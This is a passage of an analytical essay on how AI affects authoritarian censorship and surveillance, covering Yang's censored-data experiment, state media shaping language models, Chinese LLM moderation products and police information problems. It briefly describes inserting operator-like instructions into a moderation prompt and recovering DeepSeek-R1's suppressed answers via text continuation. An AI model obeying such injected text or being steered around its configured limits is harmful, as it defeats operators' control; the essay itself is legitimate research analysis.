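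The original abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), describes a crisis as a time "when people reveal their true preferences". That may be too simple, because when a government looks likely to fall, some of its supporters will join the other side to protect themselves, and their posts will be no more sincere than the earlier praise. The censor wants to delete these posts whether or not they are sincere, so this does not affect Yang's result, but it would matter to a ruler trying to learn what people really thought.

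### Why more of the same data barely helped

The negligible gain from more Weibo posts is perhaps the most informative result, because it suggests that the problem is more than a shortage of examples. If repression removed nine in ten dissenting posts at random, a censor could make up for the loss by collecting ten times as many posts. Yang's result makes more sense if some kinds of dissent were missing altogether, or if the surviving posts were not typical of what people would have written without repression.

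Statisticians can correct some distortions of this kind. Suppose that without repression a share *s* of all posts would be dissenting, and that repression removes a fraction *d* of these but no others. The share of dissenting posts among those left is

*s*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *sd*).

If 10 per cent of posts are dissenting and 80 per cent of those are removed, only about 2 per cent of the remaining posts are dissenting. Anyone who knows the removal rate can correct for this by counting each surviving dissenting post five times. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) argues more generally that the problem of distortion in text classification can be solved if the distortion rates are known.

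It also explains why outsiders cannot easily find those rates for Chinese social media. The government's aims change, and because platforms earn money from traffic, they do not fully comply with its demands. A platform knows how much it deletes, but not how many people decided against posting. And if *d* is 100 per cent for some kind of post, there are none left to give extra weight.

An AI that learns only from domestic posts is limited by the information in them. A better program might use the same posts more efficiently, but it could not recover arguments that nobody had written down. The Twitter result shows that one way around this limit is to find people who have written those arguments down elsewhere.

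### Borrowing speech from free countries

Chinese speakers on Twitter discuss many of the same subjects as Weibo users, but with less reason to censor themselves. Their posts gave Yang's software examples of the dangerous language missing at home. Farrell concludes that authoritarian governments have "a hidden dependency" on freer countries. One of his readers compared this to an old joke in which the Soviets conquer the world but leave Finland capitalist so they can find out what goods should cost.

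Data borrowed from Western platforms is only a partial substitute. People who write in Chinese on Twitter don't represent people in China, and Farrell points out that their conversation differs from the one Chinese citizens would have without censorship. Law adds that Weibo and WeChat users rely on puns, euphemisms and words that sound like banned ones, which may not resemble anything on Western platforms. Hiring foreign workers to write sensitive posts has the same problem, because they often don't know the slang.

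Law also writes that, in academic simulations, foreign data did not make up for the politically biased data. This is compatible with Yang's finding, because foreign posts can improve accuracy significantly and still leave it below what uncensored domestic speech would allow. Law advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write as plainly as possible, so that the state cannot harvest their codes. That might protect the codes, but it would still give the censors the complaints and arguments behind them, which are also missing from domestic data.

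Yang and Roberts (2023) argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that censorship and propaganda make text from autocracies more uniform, and that this text also influences AI built in democracies. The effect is hard to avoid because developers who want a lot of Chinese or Russian text have to take much of it from an internet that an authoritarian government manages. Yang notes that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China and eight in ten Russian speakers live in Russia.

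### State media inside large language models

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this second flow in *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches its users Xi Jinping Thought. Then they searched for long passages that matched the wording of these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text that developers can use to train models.

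About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese documents (1.64 per cent) matched, some 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3 and 24 per cent, depending on the search term. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still include most of the copied text.

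Companies do not reveal exactly what they train their commercial models on, so the researchers looked for signs of memorisation. They took 20-word phrases typical of state media and gave models the first ten words. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

To see whether such text changes a model's answers, they gave extra training to Llama 2, an open model whose original training included relatively little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics and from similar dates had a weaker effect. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted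 articles it answered that China was a democracy.

The researchers then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, translated into the same language. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. When the questions were not about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese version about half the time, as they would by chance. The gap also appeared with questions from real users, and outside China. In an audit of 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their language, models tended to give more pro-government answers in the local language than in English where the press was less free.

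The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and nobody outside the companies can change a commercial model's training data to test the effect. Chinese-language text might also be more favorable to China for reasons unrelated to the state. The Llama experiment is the best reply to that objection, because scripted articles shifted the model's answers more than other news on similar events did. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies settles the matter alone, but together they make a good case that state media affects the models.

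More capable models were affected at least as much. With another model as the judge, the answer to the Chinese question was more favourable 72.6 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for the stronger GPT-4o. The figures were 68.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. The researchers also repeated the main audits on the newest models available at publication and found the same pattern.

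But a model that gives more critical answers in English than in Chinese has clearly learned some of the criticism, and a censor could use the model to recognise criticism in Chinese. The slant would be more of a problem for an official who asked the model, in Chinese, what people thought of the leadership. He might get back phrases his own government had scripted and mistake them for public opinion.

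### Sorting posts is not measuring opinion

Yang's experiment measured how well software sorted posts for censorship. A system can do that well and still be useless for learning what people think, but commentators have sometimes treated the experiment as a test of that second use. Farrell takes it to show that machine learning does not let authoritarian governments see what their public wants while still suppressing dissent. The newsletter Pluralistic introduced it as evidence on whether AI trained on the posts of self-censoring citizens would mislead a ruler about what they think.

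Suppose 60 per cent of the people in a city oppose a policy and the rest support it, but only one opponent in 20 dares to post about it, compared with one supporter in four. For every 100 people, there are three posts against the policy and ten in favour. Software that sorted every post correctly would report 23 per cent opposition. A censor could still use it to find critical posts, but a mayor who used it to gauge public opinion would badly underestimate the opposition.

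Preference falsification adds to this second error but has little effect on censorship. If a frightened opponent writes a post praising the policy, the censor wants to leave it up, so software that labels it acceptable is right. But an opinion count that includes the post wrongly records the writer as a supporter. Yang's accuracy results therefore cannot show how wrong such counts are, or whether a more capable AI could correct them with other evidence. For the same reason, software that overcame the weakness Yang found would improve censorship, but not necessarily opinion counts.

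### Would a large language model have the same weakness?

Yang writes that changing the algorithms, computing power or volume of data is not enough to solve the authoritarian data problem. His experiment supports the claim about volume for an AI that has only censored text to work with. Since that text lacks the censored speech, there is good reason to think better algorithms and more computing power would not be enough for such an AI either. But large language models also learn from uncensored text. The text available for training them has included histories of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, exiles' memoirs, and articles explaining how Chinese internet users avoid the censors. An operator can also describe in a few sentences what to look for, without first collecting thousands of labelled posts.

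Yang's results suggest that training on foreign text should help. Adding Twitter posts made his software more accurate, and a large language model starts with far more foreign text than he added. Its accuracy should depend much less on what people in China dare to post when the topic is an event or argument that people abroad have written about openly. The drop in accuracy probably will not carry over for these topics, but the model still depends on writing from free countries to supply the missing data.

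New expressions are harder for AI to censor. Before Xi and Putin's conversation in September 2025, a post about living to 150 was probably about health, and a model trained earlier would have had no reason to flag it. Law's conclusion that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read" was fair for software that needed many examples of each idea, but it is too strong for current models. If an operator told a current model about the conversation, it could recognise many jokes about it, including new ones. Someone, or some other system, would still have to notice that the subject had become sensitive. When protesters held up blank sheets of paper in 2022, there were no words for software to read, and it would have needed information about what was happening around them.

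Some coded messages can't be decoded from their text alone, however capable the AI. If two friends agree in person that "going fishing" means joining a march, the message "fishing on Sunday?" looks the same as a real invitation to go fishing. The police would need other data, such as the friends' locations on Sunday, to tell the difference. But a code like this is of little use for recruiting strangers. To bring in a crowd, organisers have to explain the code to many people or make it easy to guess, and then an AI can probably learn it too. Repression may therefore leave private plans hidden from a capable AI, but do much less to hide a public campaign.

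A state could also recreate the old weakness by filtering a model's training data. *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* argues that a model trained on pre-censored text may be unable to identify the content its makers wanted it to control, and suggests that a government determined to censor a model would do better to wait until after the main training. Some Chinese models appear to retain forbidden knowledge in this way. DeepSeek-R1, for example, gives heavily censored answers in conversation, but testers have recovered much more truthful ones by giving it text to continue. A government could keep a fully informed model for its censors and offer the public a restricted one. If it did not, the reason would be its own caution about who may have forbidden knowledge, which better AI would not change.

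As of December 2026, nobody else appears to have published a replication of Yang's experiment with large language models. Yang's dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, uses experiments with commercial AI and open-source language models, and concludes that authoritarian politics both increase and limit AI's usefulness for repression. *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (2025) uses BERT, an earlier kind of language model, to help predict which posts Chinese censors will remove. It does not compare levels of repression, so it cannot show whether the effect Yang found has shrunk.

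A useful repeat would give the same posts to software like Yang's and to a current large language model, and compare how much accuracy each loses as repression rises. The posts would need to come from a crisis that began after the model's training ended. Otherwise the model might do well only because it had learned the slogans' meanings from later accounts. The researchers would also have to test the model with and without a short briefing on the news. If the briefing removed most of the errors, censors would mainly need to notice new subjects quickly, but if it made little difference, the codes themselves would be the obstacle.

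## What have large language models changed in censorship and opinion monitoring since 2023?

Chinese companies began using large language models for censorship before researchers had measured how well the models recognise dissent. Baidu, which runs one of the country's biggest search engines, sells censorship software based on its Ernie models. Outsiders know about such projects mainly from sales material, job advertisements, leaked files and the activity of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI has banned. They can learn a good deal from these sources about what officials and companies want, but very little about how often the software is right.

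### Keyword lists, classifiers and reviewers

Older platform censorship starts with a keyword filter, which checks each post against a list of banned words and phrases. Other software transcribes text in images and speech in videos so the filter can check those too. Filters are fast and almost free to run, but they match characters without regard to meaning. Someone who wants to mention the Tiananmen massacre of 4 June 1989 can write "May 35th", and the post will pass until a censor adds that phrase to the list. A ban on "June 4th" also blocks posts about dinner plans for that date.

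Platforms then added classifiers, which learn from labelled posts as the software in Yang's experiment did. A classifier scores each new post for how likely it is to break the rules. The platform deletes posts that score above an upper threshold it sets, publishes those below a lower one and sends the rest to a human reviewer, whose decisions can be used to train the next version of the classifier.

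Human reviewers are the bottleneck, especially in a crisis. Suppose a platform receives ten million posts a day and its software can't classify one in 100. If a reviewer gets through 1,000 posts a day, the platform needs 100 reviewers. Then a scandal doubles the number of posts and, because people are saying unfamiliar things, the software can't classify one in 20. The daily queue grows from 100,000 posts to a million, which requires 1,000 reviewers. The platform can't hire 900 people overnight, so it must either delete many harmless posts or let dangerous ones through.

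### What a language model does differently

An invented post about the party secretary of a small city reads: "Secretary Chen's nephew has sold his villa. When the tree falls, the monkeys scatter." The second sentence is an old Chinese saying about followers who desert a patron once he loses power. The post contains no banned word, and a classifier trained on other scandals might label it as property gossip.

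To check the post with a language model, the operator sends a prompt that sets out the rules in ordinary Chinese. The prompt can also include recent news and earlier messages in the conversation. It ends with the post and a request for a category and a short reason. The saying probably appeared many times in the model's training data, often in stories about fallen officials.

It also uses each word's context. The embeddings that Yang and Roberts compared give "tree" the same list of numbers wherever it appears. A language model recalculates the numbers from the surrounding words, so "tree" near "party secretary" gets different numbers from "tree" in a post about gardening. That helps the model connect the tree with Chen and reply that the post hints at his fall.

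If the propaganda department bans jokes about villas the next morning, the operator only has to add a sentence to the language model's prompt, whereas retraining a classifier might take longer than the scandal lasts.

A language model can also improve the older classifiers. Running a large model on every post costs far more than running a classifier, so a platform may instead have the model label 100,000 posts and then train a small classifier on them. The classifier still screens the daily posts, but the platform doesn't have to pay people to label its training examples.

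In the crisis above, a language model that settled nine in ten of the undecided posts would cut the queue from a million to 100,000, which the existing 100 reviewers could handle. In ordinary times, the platform could lay off 90 of the reviewers, or it could keep them all and widen censorship by having them check posts that it used to publish unread.

Language models have weaknesses that keyword filters lack. A model may wrongly flag the saying about monkeys in a post about a bankrupt football club. Because the model receives its rules and the post as one stretch of text, a user can also try to insert a sentence that looks like an instruction from the operator, such as a request to file the post under sports.

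### A dataset on an unsecured server

Marc Hofer of the newsletter NetAskari found a large set of news articles and prompts on an unsecured server in China. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) analysed part of the set. Each article came with the same instruction, which told the model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management". The model had to put the article into one of 38 categories so that the results could be used in a public opinion monitoring service.

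Public opinion monitoring, which means tracking online speech and reporting on it to officials, is a large business in China. It grew rapidly after a scandal in 2007, when parents searching for their missing children exposed brick kilns in Shanxi province that held more than 400 people in conditions close to slavery. Anger spread online faster than censors could contain it. State media, technology companies and universities soon set up monitoring centres, and by 2013 local governments made up 57 per cent of the industry's clients.

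The dataset's categories suggest what such clients worry about. Most are mundane, such as culture and sports, but the prompt gives the highest priority to military matters, social developments and current affairs. Social developments include "social problems, livelihood contradictions, emergencies", which covers stories like the one in Shanxi. The only specific example in any of the 38 definitions is Taiwan's political situation. The articles date from about February to December 2024 and include a report on a doctor jailed for fraudulent diagnoses and advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge.

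Whoever wrote the prompt evidently wanted a language model to do the sorting that monitoring companies used to pay people for. The plan was practical. When China Media Project gave Baidu's public chatbot the prompt and an article, the chatbot returned one of the categories in a format that other software can read.

The accuracy of the sorting is unknown. The researchers found stories about officials sentenced for corruption under both "social developments" and "current affairs", which may be because the model made mistakes or because the categories overlap. The model also sorted articles only by subject, so a cheerful bulletin about Indian and Chinese soldiers on the Himalayan border and a since-deleted warning about North Korea both counted as military news. A censor would need a further step to decide which of them to delete.

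The dataset's origin is also uncertain. China Media Project links the server to Baidu and sometimes writes as if the data were Baidu's, but it could not confirm that they were, or find out whether regulators had dictated the categories.

The dataset contains 133,000 items and takes up 300 gigabytes, according to Global Voices, an international citizen-media site. If both figures are right, the average item is over two megabytes, hundreds of times the size of a typical article's text, so most of the volume must be something else. A hundred people who each sorted 400 articles a day could finish 133,000 in under four days, so the dataset looks more like a sample for developing or training a system than the full flow of a national monitoring operation. Global Voices also quotes Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at Berkeley and thinks a model trained on such instructions "would significantly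 improve" the efficiency and precision of state control. His prediction is reasonable, but nobody has used this dataset to test it.

### What Chinese users asked ChatGPT for

OpenAI blocks access from China, but people there get around the block with VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The company publishes reports on some of the accounts it bans. These reports are unusual evidence because the users probably didn't expect outsiders to read what they typed. Many still had reason to exaggerate, since they were drafting sales pitches for clients or progress reports for superiors.

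In February 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described users, apparently in China, whose activity seemed connected to a surveillance operation. They used ChatGPT to debug code and to write what looked like sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant", a tool for monitoring social media. OpenAI saw no evidence that the tool ran on its models, according to its more detailed report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*.

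OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes two more plans. One user wanted promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another, probably connected to a government body, wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people linked to Uyghurs. OpenAI could not confirm that any government body had used either tool. Comparing bookings with police records is ordinary database work, and ChatGPT was used only to help write the proposal.

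OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the closest thing to a system in use. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", a campaign to harass and discredit critics at home and abroad. According to the user, one province had 300 operators, and AI helped with monitoring, profiling and translation. Teams there had supposedly experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that an agency can download and run on its own computers.

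OpenAI matched several of the user's claims to material online, including a hashtag against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi and fake obituaries of a living dissident. It couldn't confirm the trials of Chinese models. The matches make the user more credible, but they concern propaganda, which outsiders can see, unlike monitoring. The user also reported that of more than 50,000 posts the unit had made on Western platforms, fewer than 150 drew over 300 shares or comments. Admitting such poor results perhaps makes it less likely that the user invented everything else, and "experimented" is a modest claim anyway.

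OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users whose vocabulary resembled that of China's police. They asked ChatGPT to assess the risk to public opinion from protests, school bullying, petitioners and crowd movements in Shanghai. These users were already monitoring opinion, not just planning to, though there is no sign that they did so on a large scale. They also asked for an outline of a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send out warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on collecting it.

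These cases can't show how common such systems are, because an agency that runs DeepSeek on its own servers will not appear in OpenAI's records. OpenAI also presents its reports as part of a case for "democratic AI" against authoritarian rivals, so it has a reason to publicise Chinese examples.

### Censorship as a product

Chinese law makes platforms responsible for what their users post, so even a small games company needs some way to censor. Ryan and colleagues describe the resulting market, in which Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, sell censorship tools to smaller firms. Baidu's platform screens and scores text, images, audio, video and live streams. Depending on the score, it blocks a post, limits its spread or queues it for human review. A second Baidu product sorts the queue, logs the reviewers' decisions and, according to the company, feeds them back into training.

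Tencent's software also tracks how people behave and raises the penalties for repeat offenders. In workplace apps, it can check nicknames, group chats and internal announcements for forbidden content. Eefung, a smaller company in Changsha, says its tool makes writing public opinion reports more than ten times as efficient. All of this comes from the vendors, and Ryan and colleagues give no accuracy figures. They think AI has made Chinese censorship faster, larger in scale and subtler without transforming it outright.

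For users, the spread of these tools may matter more than improvements in the best ones. People who couldn't discuss a subject on WeChat might once have moved to a small forum with two overworked moderators. If the forum can rent Baidu's software, they lose that option, even if the software is no better than what the largest platforms already had.

In September 2025, more than 500 gigabytes of data leaked from companies associated with the Great Firewall, the system that filters China's connections to the foreign internet. DomainTools' *Inside the Great Firewall Part 1* lists source code, work logs and internal tickets among more than 100,000 documents. Leaked engineering files like these are usually better evidence than brochures, because engineers write bug reports to get faults fixed. The leak exposed Geedge Networks, which exports similar technology to other governments.

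Law summarises the research group InterSecLab's analysis of the leaked material. AI at several layers of the exported system looks for unusual patterns in network traffic and flags users or connections as suspicious. Human analysts then review the alerts, adjust the system's sensitivity and decide what to do. Law does not say how often the alerts were right.

Software that detects VPN use does a different job from software that reads posts. Encryption hides the content of many messages from whoever runs the network, but usually leaves their timing, size and destination visible. Software can learn which patterns in this data suggest that somebody is using a VPN. A better language model would add little, because it would have no readable text to analyze.

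### The cases left to people

Even on platforms with access to the text of posts, people still make many of the difficult decisions. Law writes that AI does the first scan and human reviewers have the final say, particularly over ambiguous posts. He attributes this to a shortage of dissenting speech for AI to learn from, and sees a little hope in it for Chinese dissidents. However, he is an activist writing partly to encourage others, and he does not test how current models handle ambiguous posts.

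Ryan and colleagues looked at about 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers. Employers asked for "political acumen" and a feel for what might become news, and typically offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, which is low for white-collar work. Reviewers also had to help improve the software by reporting its mistakes and explaining new slang. Demand was large enough to support more than 3,000 recruitment firms that supplied censors.

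The report concludes that machines still struggle with satire and the party's shifting red lines. Job advertisements are weak evidence for that, because they show whom employers want to hire, not what employers have found AI unable to do. But low wages can't fully explain why employers still hire human reviewers. A reviewer who earns 4,500 yuan a month and checks 1,000 posts a day costs about 0.2 yuan (three US cents) per post, and a small language model can read a short post for much less.

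One reason to keep human reviewers is that nobody has written down all the rules. Officials often leave the limits vague, which makes cautious companies delete more than they have to. An experienced reviewer picks up hints from recent punishments, official newspapers and calls from the authorities. A language model could use much of this too if somebody put it into the prompt, so part of the difficulty is a lack of information about what the government wants, which nobody can supply when officials have not yet decided.

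Platforms also keep human reviewers to protect themselves from blame. If a forbidden post spreads, the platform has to answer to the regulator, and a manager who can say that two trained employees checked the post is in a better position than one who relied on AI. This would keep some reviewers employed even if the AI made fewer mistakes than they did. This limit on automation comes from incentives, and a government could remove it by accepting review by a certified AI system as sufficient.

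Ryan and colleagues expect better AI to shrink the reviewers' role. The reviewers contribute to this because every correction they make can become a training example for the software.

### Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Kazakh

Chinese language models are much weaker in the country's minority languages. According to Ryan and colleagues, DeepSeek and the other large commercial models perform poorly in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, so millions of people post things that Chinese-language censorship systems can't filter. They attribute this to the market, since China has only about 12 million Uyghurs and six million Tibetans among 1.4 billion people, and a company would earn little from serving them better. This explanation is less convincing for Korean, because South Koreans have put an enormous amount of text online.

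The gap became more awkward for the government in mid-2026, when a law on "ethnic unity" came into force. The law requires content that undermines that unity to be deleted and reported. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) report that models still wrote hate speech when Lopez asked in Kazakh or Mongolian. They take this as a sign that AI can't yet police minority languages as the law demands.

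The test measures whether a model refuses a request, but a censor needs a model that can recognise forbidden content in other people's posts. A model that can write hate speech in Kazakh must know some Kazakh, and its makers may not have trained it to refuse in that language. A direct test would give the model a mixture of harmless and forbidden Kazakh posts and count its mistakes.

The state is paying for models in minority languages, where companies see no profit. In 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. One of its aims is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would follow topics, analyse sentiment and give early warnings. Tibetan Review relays developers' claims that a Tibetan model called SunshineGLM understands the language well and answers accurately. Lopez and Ottinger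 also find that the state has made progress, but that this progress has not reached the commercial models people use. Some employers advertise for reviewers who read Tibetan and Uyghur.

Repression makes the developers' work harder because it removes text that a Mongolian model could have learned from. PEN America's *Save Our Mother Tongue* reports that since 2020 the authorities have closed Mongolian cultural sites and censored cultural expression online. Writing from independent Mongolia could replace some of the lost text, but people there mostly use the Cyrillic alphabet, while Mongolians in China use the traditional script. Closing the sites where people write in Mongolian also reduces the government's need for software that can read the language.

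### Which limits have gone

With large language models, censors no longer need to label thousands of examples before software can begin sorting text on a new subject. China Media Project used only a prompt to get a public chatbot to sort an article into one of 38 categories. The shortage of human readers has also largely ended for Chinese text that platforms already hold, because software can now give each suspicious post the kind of attention that once required a person. Both limits came from what software could do, so these gains should carry over to transformative AI.

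It is less clear how much trouble automated systems still have with irony and allusion. A current model given the news about Secretary Chen would probably understand the remark about monkeys, but how often Chinese platforms catch such posts is unknown. The public evidence is also old for such a fast-moving field. The leaked articles end in December 2024, the job advertisements date from 2025, and the police-linked user wrote about models much weaker than today's. People probably handle a smaller share of the difficult cases now than these sources suggest.

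Language models are weak in minority languages partly because their capabilities are limited. Better models can learn more from small amounts of text and from related languages. More text would also help, but the government is destroying text in these languages even as it funds more.

Language models don't help with information that the text they analyse doesn't contain. One of the Chinese users whom OpenAI banned in 2025 asked ChatGPT to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia. The answer drew only on public information, which did not include their names. A more capable model with the same sources might have made a better guess, but police with the organisers' phone records would have had little need to guess.

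## Have surveillance states been short of analysts or short of good data?

A security agency can miss a threat because nobody read the file or because the file was wrong. AI that matches human analysts would let an agency read and compare an almost unlimited number of files. This would solve the problem if good reports had been piling up unread. It would help much less if officials had falsified the reports, or if the people worth reporting on had told nobody what they thought.

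Suppose an agency receives 10,000 reports a month. Its analysts read *R* of them, and *T* of the 10,000 are true and worth knowing. The number of useful findings can't be higher than the smaller of the two:

findings ≤ min(*R*, *T*).

Suppose analysts can read 500 reports. If 2,000 of the reports collected are true, the analysts can produce at most 500 useful findings, while AI that reads every report could produce up to 2,000. If only 100 are true, neither could produce more than 100.

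An agency might have 10,000 reports, of which 100 are true, and analysts who can read only 500. They could find all 100 only if they knew which reports to open. If they picked at random, they would find about five, so AI that read every report could find 20 times as many. But it would have to tell the true reports apart from the 9,900 others, and a carefully faked report may look just like a true one. The agency would therefore need a way to check its reports more than a faster way to read them.

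### Too few people for too many files

Few states have put as large a share of their people into surveillance as East Germany. *The Lives of Others* (Jedlitschka 2012), an article about the Stasi's archives, reports that the Stasi had 91,000 full-time employees for a population of 16.4 million, or one for every 180 people, while the Soviet KGB had one for every 595. The Stasi also had 189,000 informants in 1989. Its central card file covered six million people, about a million of them West Germans, and the surviving archive includes about 100 kilometres of paper and 39 million index cards.

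Somebody had to write or at least file every page, so the size of the archive doesn't prove that files went unread. But paper files were hard to combine. Comparing a list of Leipzig churchgoers with a list of emigration applicants could take days of going through cards, whereas software can do it in seconds.

Even so, a shortage of staff is a poor explanation for the fall of East Germany's government in 1989. Jedlitschka writes that the pace of change stunned everyone, including Stasi employees. East Germany had more than three times as many secret police per head as the Soviet Union, yet its government fell first. This comparison is weak evidence because the two collapses were connected and had many causes, but it doesn't support the idea that more officers would have saved the regime.

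China has far fewer surveillance specialists per person than the Stasi had. *The Sentinel State* (Pei, 2023) describes Chinese surveillance as above all labour-intensive, despite its high-tech reputation. Pei told Kuo (2024) in an interview that the police ministry's domestic security agency probably has about 100,000 agents. At the Stasi's ratio of agents to population, it would have 8.4 million. The Communist Party makes up the difference with what Pei calls distributed surveillance, in which universities, state-owned companies and neighbourhood committees watch the people around them. Party committees at every level of government coordinate the work.

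Informants do most of the watching. Pei told the China Leadership Monitor that the most ordinary kind probably number between 9.8 and 15.4 million, or 0.7 to 1.1 per cent of the population, and that most are unpaid. The Stasi's informants made up about 1.2 per cent of East Germans, so China has recruited a similar share of its population. The police also run their own informants. According to Chinascope, Pei estimates that there were 560,000 "special intelligence personnel" in 2022 and that there are between 830,000 and 1.2 million "eyes and ears" in any given year.

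*Behind the Golden Shield* (Schwarck, 2017) cites a Chinese estimate that police intelligence departments had 28,000 analysts nationwide in 2015. If each ordinary informant sent one report a month and all the reports reached those analysts, each analyst would have 350 to 550 to read a month. In Cheung's interview *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (2024), Pei says only about 3 per cent of the information from these informants is "enemy intelligence", such as what a particular dissident is doing. The analyst would therefore read several hundred reports to find a dozen or so about known opponents. Most reports probably stop at local party offices, which have even less time for analysis.

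Pei's totals are rough. He built them from yearbooks in which Chinese counties list their achievements, and officials who want their county to look vigilant have reason to count informants who haven't reported anything for years. If the counts are inflated, China has fewer reports to read than estimates based on his totals would suggest, and a smaller shortage of analysts.

Another part of the shortage is of people to check on targets in person. Between 7.3 and 12.7 million people are on two large watch lists, and local officials and informants have to verify where they are. Around politically sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, local authorities sometimes assign five people to watch one target. Pei thinks the system could be overwhelmed if another 1 per cent of the population turned to protest. AI could track the phones of everyone on a list twice as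 long, but it couldn't physically stop a petitioner from catching the train to Beijing.

NetAskari reports that the Chinese police have also traditionally collected far more digital data than they could process. "Smart Policing", the 2018 police handbook on which its account is based, repeatedly discusses this problem. Even if police could store everything about 1.3 billion people, a single search might take a long time. Much of the handbook therefore concerns storage and formats for exchanging data. One of its solutions is to combine several of a person's identifiers into a single code, so that software can find the same person quickly in hotel, rail and phone records.

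That is a shortage of computing power and good database design, which can affect even a police force with plenty of analysts. Better hardware and ordinary engineering have probably eased the shortage since 2018, but hardware may still limit more ambitious projects. *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk* (Barnes, 2026) reports on research into a Chinese company that struggled to develop predictive surveillance while American restrictions were in place.

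### Officials who decide what the ruler sees

Extra analysts help least when the people being assessed supply the data. In 2016 the political scientist Jeremy Wallace compared the growth figures on which Chinese local officials' promotions depended with electricity use, which normally rises with output but attracted less attention from superiors. The gap between the two widened in years when a province changed its leaders. Innocent causes of a gap, such as a shift from steel mills to offices, wouldn't normally coincide with changes of leadership.

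*Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) cites research on the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward. The research found that provincial leaders with more to gain from promotion were more likely to falsify figures on the grain the state collected, and that this led to more deaths.

A capable AI could repeat Wallace's comparison for every county and every month, and add satellite pictures or freight records. This would catch officials who had altered one figure but not the others. But once officials knew about the check, they would have a reason to alter the electricity figures too. The check works best with data that local officials neither control nor expect anyone to use against them.

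Officials can also mislead their superiors without writing anything false. Pan and Chen studied leaked emails from the propaganda department of a prefecture in south central China, which they call J Prefecture. The department monitored online complaints and wrote reports on them, some for the provincial government and some only for circulation within the prefecture. Pan and Chen used hand-coding and machine learning to find 643 such reports from 2012 to 2014, covering 3,423 complaints, and compared what the department sent to the province with what it kept within the prefecture.

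Complaints that accused the prefecture's own government of embezzlement, graft or violence were less likely to reach the province than complaints about pollution or schools. The prefecture was also less likely to pass on accusations against a county whose leaders had worked with the prefecture's leaders or came from the same place, and more likely to pass on accusations against unconnected counties.

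Pan and Chen considered whether the department held back accusations of corruption because officials thought some complaints were unreliable, based on hearsay or too minor for their superiors (Stanford News, 2018). But these legitimate reasons alone would not explain why the accused county's connections affected what the department held back.

An AI at provincial headquarters checking the incoming reports would have found little wrong, because the manipulation was mostly by omission. But the large majority of the complaints were still online, on websites the prefecture had no power to censor. If the province had read those websites itself, it wouldn't have had to rely on the prefecture to report honestly. The province lacked good data partly because it had too few people to read what was already public. This evidence comes from one prefecture more than a decade ago, but wherever citizens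 complain in public, superiors could use AI to read the complaints directly, bypassing the officials who filter them.

Rivalry, as well as self-protection, makes police records less reliable. Schwarck describes how Chinese police departments in the 1980s and 1990s treated intelligence as the property of whoever had collected it. They withheld information from other departments for fear of helping a rival, or threw it away if they had no use for it themselves. An AI analyst with access could reveal withheld records, but it couldn't recover those a department had thrown away. It also couldn't always repair the careless entries made by the untrained officers NetAskari describes. Software may spot an identity number that doesn't match the name, but if an officer leaves out a visit, the record looks the same as if the visit had never happened.

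### What communist parties managed to find out

Martin Dimitrov argues in *Dictatorship and Information* that communist governments became especially good at measuring dissent through the party, state security and internal journalism (reporting meant for officials and kept from the public). If he is right, rulers can repress their citizens and still learn about their complaints.

Dimitrov's *What the Party Wanted to Know* describes how letters of complaint served as a "barometer of public opinion" in communist Bulgaria. A family that wants its leaking roof repaired has a good reason to be frank about it. The letter doesn't reveal whether the family wants the party gone. But a thousand such letters from one district could warn the leadership of trouble there, and fear distorts them less than it distorts applause at a rally.

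The secret police picked up less obvious signs of the public mood. *Dream Monitoring* (Dimitrov 2019) presents a 1957 report on religious activity in villages around Bulgaria's largest Orthodox monastery. The report covers new brotherhoods led by priests and local rumours about dreams. People presumably weren't choosing their words to please the police when they passed such rumours on to their neighbours.

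Dimitrov's work makes AI analysts look more useful to an autocrat. If citizens already send in frank complaints, it would be valuable to read them all, group those with a common cause and notice a sudden rise in their number, and much of that is work for analysts.

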